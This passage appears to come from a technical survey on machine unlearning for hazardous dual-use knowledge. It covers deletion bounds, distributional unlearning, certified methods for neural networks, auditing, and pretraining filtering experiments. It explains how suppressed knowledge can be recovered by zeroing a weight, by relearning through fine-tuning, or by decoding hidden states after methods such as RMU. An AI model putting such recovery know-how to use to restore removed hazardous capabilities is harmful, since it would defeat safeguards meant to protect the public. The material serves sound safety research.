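| 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.06 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −7.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The developer could add the halfway input to the retained data to protect it, but a model with two weights can't match three conflicting targets. If ρ = 0.9 and the developer gives all three equal importance, the model predicts 1.16 instead of 1 on e₁, 0.67 instead of 0.97 on the halfway input, and 0.16 instead of 0 on the hazardous one.

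A larger model may be able to satisfy all three. Suppose it has a third feature that equals 1 for hazardous inputs and 0 for all others. Weights of (1, 0, −0.9) then give 0 on the hazardous input and leave every benign prediction the same as after retraining. But the first two weights still produce 0.9 on the hazardous input, so anyone who sets the third weight to zero gets the hazardous prediction back. The larger model keeps its benign ability by suppressing the hazardous prediction, while the knowledge remains in the other weights. The example shows that how much benign ability a model loses by going below the retrained reference depends on how much of the hazardous answer the benign data already supply, but it doesn't prove that a language model must lose any.

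### Dual-use knowledge in biology and cybersecurity

In biology, culturing yeast is close to e₁ in the example, a recipe for a biological agent is the hazardous input, and much of the expert virology that the WMDP benchmark targets lies in between. A virologist developing a vaccine would ask questions in that middle region, and the model's answers to them could get much worse without any loss showing on a test of general biology.

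Cybersecurity may be harder still. A program that finds unpatched servers helps both an attacker who wants to break in and an administrator who wants to repair them. The hazardous and benign inputs can be identical (ρ = 1), in which case no setting of the weights separates them. The two uses differ in who is asking and why, which a model often can't determine from the question. A developer might reserve the original model for vetted specialists and release the unlearned one to everyone else, so that fewer legitimate users lose accuracy.

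The deletion bounds do not measure how much useful ability a model loses when such knowledge is removed. That loss grows with the overlap between the knowledge being removed and the knowledge worth keeping, while the bounds depend on the number of deleted examples, not their content. Deleting ten thousand documents on a topic unrelated to anything useful may cause no loss, while deleting a hundred on a dual-use topic, and then suppressing what can still be inferred from the remaining data, may cause a large one.

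### Distance from one distribution, closeness to another

In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) propose a theory whose central quantity is this overlap. The data to forget follow a distribution p₁, and the data to preserve follow p₂. The developer deletes some of the p₁ samples from the training data, and p is the resulting distribution.

They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually occurred. KL(q‖p) is the average extra log-loss from using p to predict data that really come from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. An edited distribution p achieves distributional unlearning at levels a and b if

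KL(p₁‖p) ≥ a and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ b.

So p must predict the unwanted data badly and the preserved data well. These are the two requirements on F_H and F_B from the start of the section, with a minimum on one and a maximum on the other. (The paper writes α and ε for the two levels, which have other meanings in the deletion bounds.)

For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the paper gives the exact trade-off. Let K = KL(p₁‖p₂) be the distance between the unwanted and the preserved data. A developer who keeps only the preserved data has p = p₂, which achieves a removal of K at no cost. For any larger a, the smallest possible b is

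(√a − √K)².

If two bell curves have variance 1 and means 2 apart, then K = 2, and a removal of 2 adds no loss on the preserved data. A removal of 8 adds a loss of 2, because the mean of p has to move past the preserved data to a point 4 units from the unwanted mean. If the means are only 0.5 apart, K is 0.125, and even a removal of 2 adds a loss of about 1.1. In the two-weight example, too, the retrained model added no loss, and the loss began when the developer pushed the weights beyond it. The paper proves a similar trade-off for exponential families, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions.

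#### From the edited data to a model

The paper also connects the two levels, a and b, to the errors of a model trained on the edited data. If the model predicts a label from an input, its extra log-loss on unwanted data is at least a − δ₁, where δ₁ is the KL divergence between the inputs of p₁ and the inputs of p. Its extra log-loss on preserved data is at most b minus a similar term.

The δ₁ term can cancel the whole guarantee. Suppose hazardous and benign questions differ only in subject, and the same rule answers both correctly. Then all of the divergence is in the inputs, so a model trained on edited data can keep all of its accuracy on the hazardous questions, however far apart the distributions are. The constructed example had this structure, since both inputs had a target of 1.

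A language model predicts the text itself, so there is no separate input term and the full a would apply. But the result assumes a model that matches the edited distribution exactly. A trained network may not, because it generalises to text it has rarely seen, just as the linear model still predicted 0.9.

### How many samples to delete

Deleting every unwanted sample may be more than the developer needs, so Allouah and colleagues asked how few deletions are enough. Their theorems cover one-dimensional Gaussians with a known variance. The developer has n₁ unwanted and n₂ preserved samples, deletes f of the unwanted ones and fits the mean again. The result depends on r = (n₁ − f)/n₂, the number of unwanted samples left for each preserved one. Sampling noise aside, the fitted mean is a weighted average of the two original means, which gives

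removal = K/(1 + r)², cost = K(r/(1 + r))².

With 1,000 samples of each kind and no deletions, r = 1, and the removal and the cost are both K/4. After 900 random deletions, r = 0.1, the removal is 0.83K and the cost is 0.008K. Their theorem for random deletion gives looser bounds that hold with high probability on finite samples. At r = 0.1, the removal is at least 0.47K and the cost is at most 0.03K, apart from terms that shrink as n₂ grows.

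Their second theorem concerns selective deletion, which starts with the unwanted samples farthest from the mean of the preserved data. These pull the fitted mean the most, so deleting them removes more of the unwanted influence than deleting the same number at random. The advantage is largest when the two distributions are close. In simulations with means 0.5 apart, reaching half of the maximum removal took deleting 65% of the unwanted samples at random but only 18% selectively. For the most widely separated pair, the figures were 65% and 50%. The conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, published in 2026, explains that selective deletion needs fewer samples because a domain's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of them.

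For a dual-use topic, selective deletion would remove the most distinctive hazardous documents first and leave the ones that look most like ordinary science. That protects useful knowledge, but one overlooked document with a complete recipe could matter more than thousands of typical ones. The KL divergence is an average over the whole domain, so it doesn't show whether a particular dangerous fact survives.

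The experiments on real data show how much of a domain can remain after partial deletion. In each of them, Allouah and colleagues deleted part of the unwanted data and trained a small classifier again from scratch:

- In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the unwanted group was the 8.6% of comments that contained any of five common swear words. The classifier's recall on this group, meaning the share of its toxic comments that the classifier caught, stayed at about 0.88 until 80% of the group was gone. The best selective method then lowered it by nearly 20 percentage points.
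- In a collection of text messages, recall on spam fell to 0.60 after selective deletion of 70% of the spam. Random deletion needed 90%.
- In the image dataset CIFAR-10, selective deletion of half of the cat pictures halved the accuracy on cats, and random deletion needed 80%. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 82%.

The comments are the closest of the three to a dual-use topic. The classifier's score on the other comments hardly changed until 60% of the swearing comments had been removed, then declined gradually and dropped sharply when the last were removed. According to the paper, this is because comments with swear words carry information the classifier needs. The three classifiers were far simpler than a language model, and halving a score is a much weaker standard than reducing it to chance.

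### A capacity for concepts

The theorems in distributional unlearning give the smallest number of deletions that achieves a chosen level of removal. They don't provide a deletion capacity for concepts, which would be a maximum number of deletions. They also include no unlearning algorithm or (ε, δ) guarantee, since the developer retrains on the edited data.

Rearranging the Gaussian trade-off gives something similar, however. If the developer accepts an extra log-loss of b on preserved data, the largest possible removal is

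(√K + √b)².

With b = 0.01, the largest removal is 0.21 for means 0.5 apart, 2.3 for means 2 apart and 13.2 for means 5 apart. If the two distributions are identical, K is zero and the largest removal is 0.01, so the developer can only harm the unwanted data as much as the preserved data. This capacity for removal depends on how far the concept is from what the developer wants to keep, not on the number of parameters or documents. However, it applies to the edited distribution, and a neural network trained on that distribution could remove less or more.

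A body of knowledge such as virology is also unlikely to resemble a single bell curve. It includes genetics, laboratory technique and epidemiology, some of it close to ordinary medicine and some far from it. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey, 2026) treats unlearning as a statistical test between distributions and proves rules for unwanted domains with several clusters. The proofs of the trade-off itself cover shifted Gaussians of any dimension and, in one dimension, the Poisson family and shifted curves with log-concave noise, a class of single-peaked shapes. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) applies distributional unlearning to language models' representations, the lists of numbers into which a model turns text. To use either approach on hazardous knowledge, the developer still has to supply samples that represent the whole unwanted domain and decide which parts of medicine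 and computing to preserve.

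## Whether the bounds survive non-convex training at the scale of a language model

A developer can't rely on an unlearning guarantee proved for convex losses when the model is a neural network, unless the proof also works without convexity. If a limit on unlearning is proved on convex problems, no method can beat it on every problem, but a method might still beat it on transformers.

### How convexity limits the effect of a deletion

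To be faster than retraining, an unlearning algorithm needs a bound on how far retraining would move the model. A strongly convex loss provides one. At the old minimum, the slopes of the retained examples cancel those of the m deleted examples, so the retained slopes add up to at most mL, where L again limits how much one example's loss can change per unit of movement. The average slope of the retained loss at the old model is therefore at most mL/(n − m). Because this loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, a point with slope g lies within g/μ of the minimum. Retraining can then move the model by at most Lm/(μ(n − m)). Regehr and colleagues use a standard bound twice as large, 2Lm/(μ(n − m)), to set the amount of randomness in their algorithm.

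For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, between −1 and 1, and 1,000 training examples. The loss is w²/2 − w on 501 of them and w²/2 + w on the other 499. The average loss is w²/2 − 0.002w, which is lowest at w = 0.002. Deleting three examples from the larger group moves the minimum to about −0.001. This shift of 0.003 is within the bound, which is 0.012 when L = 2 and μ = 1. Adding noise a few times larger than 0.012 would hide the deletion.

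### The same deletion with two valleys

If (w² − 1)²/4 replaces w²/2 in the example, the loss has two minima, near w = −1 and w = 1, with a peak between them at about 0. Suppose training starts at exactly 0 and moves downhill. Before the deletion, the loss at 0 slopes very slightly down to the right, so training ends near 1. After the same three people withdraw, it slopes slightly down to the left, so training ends near −1. The deletion now moves the model by about 2, more than 600 times as far as it did with w²/2.

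The deletion makes the distance bound useless, but it hardly changes the retrained model's accuracy, because the valleys are almost equally deep. If both kinds of example are equally common in future, the model at −1 does as well as the model at 1.

The effect of a deletion also depends on where training starts. From w = 0.1, training ends near 1 both before and after the deletion, at points only about 0.0015 apart. A transformer's loss landscape is far more complicated, and where its training ends depends on the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The loss of such a model isn't strongly convex for any positive μ, so the bound 2Lm/(μ(n − m)) doesn't apply to it.

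The method that stores curvature has a further problem because it divides by the curvature to find the new lowest point. On top of the hill in the example, the curvature is −1, so the calculation would point the wrong way. In a large network, the curvature may be zero in some directions, which makes the division impossible. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why earlier methods of this kind don't extend to deep networks. Another is that those methods assume training has reached the lowest point.

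Some results need convexity only for their accuracy bounds:

| Method | Deletion guarantee for a neural network | Proven accuracy for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retained data | Exact | None |
| Private training, model left unchanged | Holds if training clips each example's influence and adds noise | None |
| Stored curvature | Fails | None |
| Random point near the full-data model | Fails, since its radius comes from the distance bound | None |

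The limit on accuracy that Regehr and colleagues proved gives no figure for a transformer either, because it scales with L²/μ.

### The arithmetic for a large model

Applying the convex formulas at the size of a language model gives a sense of scale, though not a prediction. The results below assume that n is 10¹⁰ documents, d is 10¹¹ parameters, ε is 1, δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the permitted excess risk α is 0.01, with constants dropped.

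| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion capacity without side information | nεα/√(d ln(1/δ)) | 66 documents |
| Deletion capacity with stored curvature | n/d^(1/4) | 18 million documents |
| Penalty for retraining without a tenth of the data | (m/n)² | 0.01 |
| ε needed to cut the retraining penalty by a factor of e | (d + 2)/2 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

#### Sixty-six documents

The capacity of 66 comes from Huang and Canonne's formula and applies to a model that its developer trains privately and never updates. Their version for strongly convex losses gives about 660. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of documents a developer might want to remove. A pretraining filter that discards 1% of the documents removes 100 million, about 1.5 million times 66.

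But filtering is a form of retraining, so the relevant comparison is the penalty in the third row. For a filter that discards 1% of the corpus, (m/n)² is 0.0001. It reaches the permitted 0.01 only when the filter discards 10%.

#### Eighteen million documents

The second figure leaves out two factors that the first includes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Including the logarithm of 1/δ reduces the second figure to about 8 million. Including the permitted risk of 0.01, which the order n/d^(1/4) treats as a constant, reduces it further to about 800,000. With both factors included, storing curvature multiplies the capacity by about 12,000 rather than 270,000.

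Nobody could run this method on such a model anyway. The curvature table has d² entries, or 10²², which would take up 20 billion terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it requires on the order of d³ operations, which would take about 30 million years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second.

#### The retraining penalty and the large ε

The 0.01 in the third row is for the most damaging possible choice of a billion documents. Removing a random tenth would add almost no error.

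The fourth row shows how little a developer could gain by accepting a looser guarantee. With ε = 5 × 10¹⁰, a deletion could make some outcomes more likely than they would be after training without the forget set, by a factor with about 22 billion digits. At ε = 1, the best possible method for these convex problems improves on retraining by about two parts in a hundred billion, ignoring constants.

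#### Documents, tokens and parameters

The choice of unit matters when a deletion request covers only part of a document. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the token is the unit, n becomes 10¹³ and the first capacity becomes 66,000 tokens, which is still 66 documents' worth of text. But if a fact takes up 20 tokens in each of 10,000 documents, deleting the documents exceeds the capacity by a factor of about 150, while deleting only the 200,000 tokens exceeds it by a factor of three. However, the theorems assume that training examples are independent draws, and neither neighbouring words in a sentence nor ten copies of one news story are independent.

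The parameter count is an equally crude measure. If private training had to add noise in only a million directions, the capacity would rise from 66 to about 21,000. Taken literally, the formula also gives smaller models a higher capacity, about 660 for a model with 10⁹ parameters. But excess risk is measured against the best model of the same size, and the best small model may be much worse than the best large one.

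The formulas assume that the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the weights and that the weights stay within a bounded set. Training a language model with its usual loss needn't meet either condition, so the permitted excess risk of 0.01 doesn't correspond to any particular number of wrong answers.

### Rewinding the training run

Researchers have also tried to prove deletion guarantees for non-convex models directly. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, give a method that needs only ordinary gradient descent and one saved copy of the model:

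1. The developer trains for T steps, saves the weights K steps before the end and adds Gaussian noise to the final weights.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads the saved weights and takes K steps on the retained data.
3. The developer adds noise again and uses the result.

If nobody saved a copy, the developer can calculate the earlier weights by reversing the training steps, as long as the steps were small.

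The proof compares this run with one that never had the forget set but began from the same initial weights. It assumes that the slope of each example's loss is at most L and changes at a rate of at most β. (The paper writes G and L for these two quantities.) With steps of size η, the two runs end within

(2mL/(βn)) · h, where h = ((1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1)(1 + ηβ)^K.

Multiplying this distance by √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives the standard deviation of the noise, for ε up to 1.

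The powers of T and K appear because two nearby models can be on opposite sides of a hill in the loss. Each training step may then multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηβ, even if both train on the same data. If the loss is convex and the steps are small, training on the same data never moves them further apart.

The noise can therefore stay large unless the developer redoes nearly the whole run. Suppose T is 1,000, ηβ is 0.01 and the request covers 1% of the data. Compared with no rewinding, redoing the last 50% of the steps reduces the noise by only about 5%, redoing 90% reduces it by 42%, and redoing 99% reduces it by 91%. Doubling the original run to 2,000 steps makes the noise required after rewinding halfway about 22,000 times as large. These are worst-case figures, and real networks may drift apart far more slowly.

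For general non-convex losses, the accuracy guarantee is also weaker than a bound on excess risk. Mu and Klabjan prove that the slope of the retained loss becomes small on average over the run, but this could happen in a poor valley or on a flat ridge. They do bound excess risk for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope can be zero only where the loss is as low as possible. According to work they cite, large networks satisfy this condition near their initial weights. The excess-risk bound includes a noise term proportional to √d. With 10¹¹ parameters and the other constants set to 1, keeping that term below 0.01 requires noise with a standard deviation of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per weight. At that noise level, a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would require unlearning to bring the weights within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the retrained weights.

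#### Tests on hospital records and faces

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on two small networks, removing all the data of randomly chosen people, who made up 1–2% of the dataset. One network, with three hidden layers, used intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would stay longer than a week. The other was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, which labelled photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

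On the hospital records, the AUC on test data stayed at 0.73 throughout. Full retraining barely changed the model there either, so the experiment reveals little about the method. The photographs were more informative:

| Face classifier | AUC on test data | AUC on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Rewound by 7–10% of the steps | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Rewound by 36–37% | 0.953 | 0.927 |
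| Rewound by 74% | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Fully retrained, no noise | 0.984 | 0.946 |

When the goal is to delete training examples, the correct target on the forget set is the retrained model's score of 0.946. All three rewound models score below it, though Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop as better unlearning. Part of the drop is general damage from the noise, since the rewound models also lose 3 to 4 points on test data, while the retrained model loses almost nothing.

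The tests also depart from the theorem by using large random batches, where the proof assumes the full dataset at every step, and by estimating L and β from samples. For the figures in the table, Mu and Klabjan gave every certified method noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 rather than calculating the noise from a chosen ε. The results are therefore better evidence of how much that noise reduces accuracy than of whether a certificate holds.

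#### What rewinding would save on a language model

The method stores only one extra copy of the weights, which is practical at any scale, but it can require a lot of compute. Developers usually show a language model most of its pretraining text only once, so until the first forgotten document appears, the run is identical to one without the forget set. Rewinding to that point and continuing without the forgotten documents gives exact deletion. If the forget set contains 1,000 documents at random positions, the first appears on average after 0.1% of training, and the developer would have to repeat the other 99.9%. Rewinding to a later point saves more compute but leaves some of the documents' influence in the saved copy, which the developer then has to hide with the noise from the formula.

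Other non-convex methods have their own obstacles. Qiao and colleagues avoid inverting the curvature table by storing a vector for each training example that estimates how the final weights would differ if that example had been left out. Deleting an example then means adding its vector to the weights. In Mu and Klabjan's comparison on the photographs, this method reduced test AUC from 0.974 to 0.965, a smaller drop than rewinding caused. But it stores n × d numbers, which is 10²¹ for the large model above, still a tenth as many as the curvature table holds. Mu and Klabjan left out a method by Eli Chien and colleagues because Chien's group had written that its non-convex bound was too loose for practical use.

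### Fine-tuning with noise

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier certified methods need a smooth loss, which excludes networks with some common activation functions. It proposes noisy fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on only the retained data, clipping the updates and adding noise as in private training.

Clipping limits how fast two runs can separate. Suppose one run starts from the original model and another starts from weights that never depended on the forget set, and both then train on the same retained data. If each update has length at most c before noise, a step of size η can push the two runs apart by at most 2ηc, whatever the shape of the loss. The distance can therefore grow by at most a fixed amount per step, rather than multiplying as it does in the rewinding bound. The noise added to each update gradually hides the difference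 between the starting points.

The amount of noise is still a problem for a large model. If the developer limits the length of the weight vector to C, the two starting points are at most 2C apart. Hiding that distance by adding Gaussian noise once, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, takes a standard deviation of about 13.6C in every weight. With 10¹¹ weights, the noise would be about 4 million times as long as the longest weight vector allowed, and would wipe out everything the model had learned. Spreading the noise over many steps gives training a chance to repair some of the damage between steps. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on noisy fine-tuning and, as its title indicates, adds the noise to one part of the parameter space at a time to keep accuracy from collapsing.

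For these methods to count as "certified", *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection* also requires the unlearned model to be statistically close to the output of some certifying algorithm that uses only the retained data. This is a looser target than ordinary retraining, because the certifying algorithm could start from random weights and fine-tune briefly on the retained data with heavy noise. Matching its output would satisfy the definition even if both models were poor.

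### Which retrained model is the reference?

For a convex loss, the retained data determine the retrained model. A transformer's retrained weights also depend on the initial weights and the order of the batches, so a certified method has to specify which retraining run it uses for comparison. Mu and Klabjan compare their unlearned model with one retrained from the same initial weights. Qiao and colleagues also assume that retraining uses the same batches in the same order, without the deleted examples.

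Another option is to treat the initial weights as part of the learner's randomness, as the formal definition allows. In the two-valley example, suppose training starts at a random point between −0.5 and 0.5. The top of the hill is at −0.002 before the deletion and at 0.001 after it, so the chance of ending in the right-hand valley changes only from 50.2% to 49.9%. Knowing only which valley the model reached therefore reveals almost nothing about the deletion (ε is about 0.006), and a little noise would hide the small shift within each valley. But someone who knew that training had started at exactly 0 could tell from the valley it reached whether the three people's data had been included, so the guarantee depends on keeping the starting point secret.

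Training order raises the same issue, except that developers choose much of the order deliberately. Yu and colleagues found that models trained on the same data in different orders diverge under identical unlearning, so a claim that an unlearned model matches a retrained one is incomplete unless it specifies the retraining order. The developer may have records of that order, but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

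The impossibility result doesn't cover methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletions, or rely on certified procedures with stronger access to the data or model. It therefore doesn't rule out rewinding or noisy fine-tuning, which both use the retained data. It also concerns a model's predictions, whereas the deletion bounds concern its weights. If a network with one weight predicts w²x for an input x, the weights 1 and −1 give identical predictions even though they are 2 apart. Only someone who obtains the weights can tell the two models apart, so a guarantee for models with published weights has to cover the weights as well.

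### Auditing a deletion without a certificate

At the scale of large language models, researchers have tested empirical evidence of deletion instead of certificates. Tiwary and colleagues ask what a developer could show a person whose data it has deleted. They measure how much lower a probability the unlearned model gives each word of an answer than the original model did, and average this gap over the answer. They call a method auditable if the average gap separates questions about deleted data from questions about retained data, and they measure the separation by AUC.

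Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap for this test, so Tiwary and colleagues train those models further until the gap on the forget set reaches 6 in log-probability, which makes each word about 400 times less likely on average. They keep the gap on retained data near zero. The gap could reveal to outsiders that someone had requested a deletion, so a second stage hides it. When a user asks a question, the system drafts an answer with the original model, measures the gap and rejects the draft if the gap is too large. It then tries again up to three times, avoiding the content words of the rejected drafts.

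The experiments used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one benchmark, TOFU, the developer first fine-tunes the model on questions about invented authors. When the 8-billion-parameter model had to forget the largest set of authors, the two stages raised the average audit score of eleven unlearning methods from 0.94 to nearly 1. The score on retained questions rose from 0.63 to 0.96. This score is the share of the new content words in the correct answer that the model reproduces.

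The results were worse on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The audit scores again rose to about 0.99, but the score on retained questions fell from 0.57 to 0.38 for news and from 0.42 to 0.40 for books. Tiwary and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter rejecting correct answers to questions it should allow, because the forget and retain sets share names, phrasing and themes. A filter for dual-use biology would probably have the same problem.

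The method makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, but provides no (ε, δ) guarantee. The original model still produces every answer, so the developer keeps all the knowledge that was meant to be deleted and relies on the filter to withhold it. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights could use the gap to extract the deleted data, and that publishing weights treated this way would carry severe privacy risks. For each method, they also choose the best of four ways to measure the gap, which could make the audit scores somewhat optimistic.

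The audit compares the unlearned model with the original, while the deletion bounds compare it with a retrained model. In the earlier example of a fact that appears in 10,000 documents, a model retrained without 1,000 of them would fail the audit because its answers hardly differ from the original's, even though retraining deletes those documents perfectly. A model trained to make the right answer 400 times less likely per word would pass, however much it differed from the retrained model.

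## What experiments on language models show

Filtering a whole body of knowledge out of the pretraining data shows what a model retrained without it would be like, with no faults added by an unlearning method. If the filtered model doesn't know the topic and is otherwise undamaged, a model retrained without the complete concept set is a worthwhile target for unlearning, and failures to remove the knowledge after training must have causes other than the choice of target.

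### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in which biology documents were in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of web text and then 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A gentler filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned those it classified as harmless to the training data.

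Some WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On a second set of 1,076 questions, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The last column below averages scores on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

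| Training data | Hazardous questions, options shown | Hazardous questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Gentler filter in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden, but 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown. Those extra points may come partly from knowledge in the remaining text and partly from skill at taking tests. The unfiltered model also knew little, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on the full benchmark. The filter, which lowered the score from 36% to 24%, therefore removed less knowledge than it might have to remove from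 a stronger model.

The strong filter lowered the average score on the general tests by about half a point, and the other two filters raised it. The convex theory did not predict serious damage either. Removing 8.42% of the data makes (m/n)² about 0.007, which is within the permitted excess risk of 0.01, ignoring constants. Much of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. O'Brien and colleagues caution that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

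### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on papers about the withheld topics. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Those tokens amount to about 0.06% of the pretraining text. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle for anyone who wants to restore the knowledge, since building the WMDP datasets cost over $200,000.

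Filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as Bogen and colleagues had predicted, because they had kept the general ability to read and reason about biology.

Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks and safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can acquire a tendency such as writing abusive text from almost anywhere, without precise knowledge. This is the same division as between concepts that have a complete concept set and those, like edge detection,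 that may not.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to study how the effect of filtering changes with scale. These models are too small to have dangerous abilities, so medicine stood in for the hazardous topic and biology for the neighbouring knowledge worth keeping. The researchers removed whole documents with medical content from some models' training data and only the medical tokens from others', so that a news story about a drought could stay without its sentence on disease.

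For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens raised the loss on medical text to the level that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing documents raised it to the level that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/30 of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size, which suggests that filtering doesn't become futile at larger scales, although current leading models are far larger than those tested.

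The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't change. Rathi and Radford also varied how much they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. At the same level of medical ignorance, removing tokens harmed the model's predictions on biology text less than removing documents did. The remaining harm comes from the overlap between medicine and biology, and it occurs even though these models never saw the removed text.

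The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a topic but had very little knowledge of it. A simple classifier reading their internal states could tell medical words from other words nearly as well as it could in an unfiltered model, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused anything else.

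Rathi and Radford also describe how hard it is to find everything that teaches a skill. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from scraps of it in its English training documents. Removing those scraps by filtering out whole documents would mean discarding a great deal of English. Rathi and Radford's own classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that other tokens may also contribute to medical ability.

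### Steering a model's internal states

In 2024, Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark, whose questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They also released a removal method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which became a standard baseline. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns a word and its context into a list of numbers called a hidden state. RMU retrains the model so that, at a chosen layer, hazardous text produces hidden states close to a fixed random direction, while ordinary text produces nearly the same hidden states as before. Later layers then receive noise when the model processes hazardous text.

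This procedure doesn't refer to a model retrained without the forget set, so the deletion guarantee doesn't describe RMU's goal. RMU works well when judged by multiple-choice questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites scores on WMDP's biology questions for a 7-billion-parameter model of 31.2% after RMU, 42.5% after NPO and 41.6% after SimNPO.

Low scores of this kind are weak evidence of removal, because knowledge that seemed lost after such methods has often proved recoverable. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish removal from suppression, which blocks an output but may leave its source in the model. They add that a refusal alone doesn't establish removal. Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, ignorance from removing tokens was about 13 times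 as durable as ignorance from RMU, and that this advantage grew with model size.

### Knowledge left in hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much of a forgotten answer a small decoder could reconstruct from a model's hidden states at every layer after unlearning. They used questions that the decoder hadn't trained on, and ran the test on invented authors (TOFU), news articles (MUSE) and WMDP's biology questions.

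Nearly every method left more information in the hidden states than the model's outputs revealed. On the biology questions, models unlearned with three methods that train on outputs gave answers with almost no hazardous content, but the decoder reconstructed a substantial amount from their hidden states. RMU had the best multiple-choice score of the methods compared but leaked heavily when tested with the decoder. Li and colleagues had found little knowledge in RMU's hidden states, but they used a simpler classifier that only chose among the answer options. Hidden states can still contain an answer that the model can no longer pick from four options.

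The test is limited for the invented authors because its 400 questions concern only 20 people. The decoder probably trained on other questions about the authors it was tested on. The WMDP finding matters more here because that knowledge came from pretraining.

#### Why outputs and hidden states can differ

To explain the difference, Reisizadeh and colleagues treat the hidden state as a signal along one direction plus random variation. The final layer turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next word. Suppose a unit step along the signal's direction changes these scores, relative to each other, by at most s. Then the output contains at most s² times the variance of the signal in information about the forgotten answer. The information in the hidden state, however, is at least

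½ log₂(1 + N/τ²) bits,

where N measures the spread of the signal and τ² is the variance of the random part along the same direction. If N is 15 times τ², the hidden state contains at least two bits, enough to pick one of four options. This is true even if s is zero and the output reveals nothing, because s depends only on the final layer and N only on the layers before it.

The two bounds aren't fully comparable, though, because only the bound on outputs is conditioned on the prompt. In this model the prompt completely determines the hidden state, so some of the information counted in the hidden-state bound may come from the question rather than from stored knowledge. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

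#### Wording and knowledge

NPO reduced the model's ability to reproduce the news articles word for word much more than its ability to answer questions about them. The reproduction score fell from 56.3 to 0.3, while the question-answering score fell from 63.7 to 41.3. The score on questions about retained news also fell, from 55.2 to 41.8.

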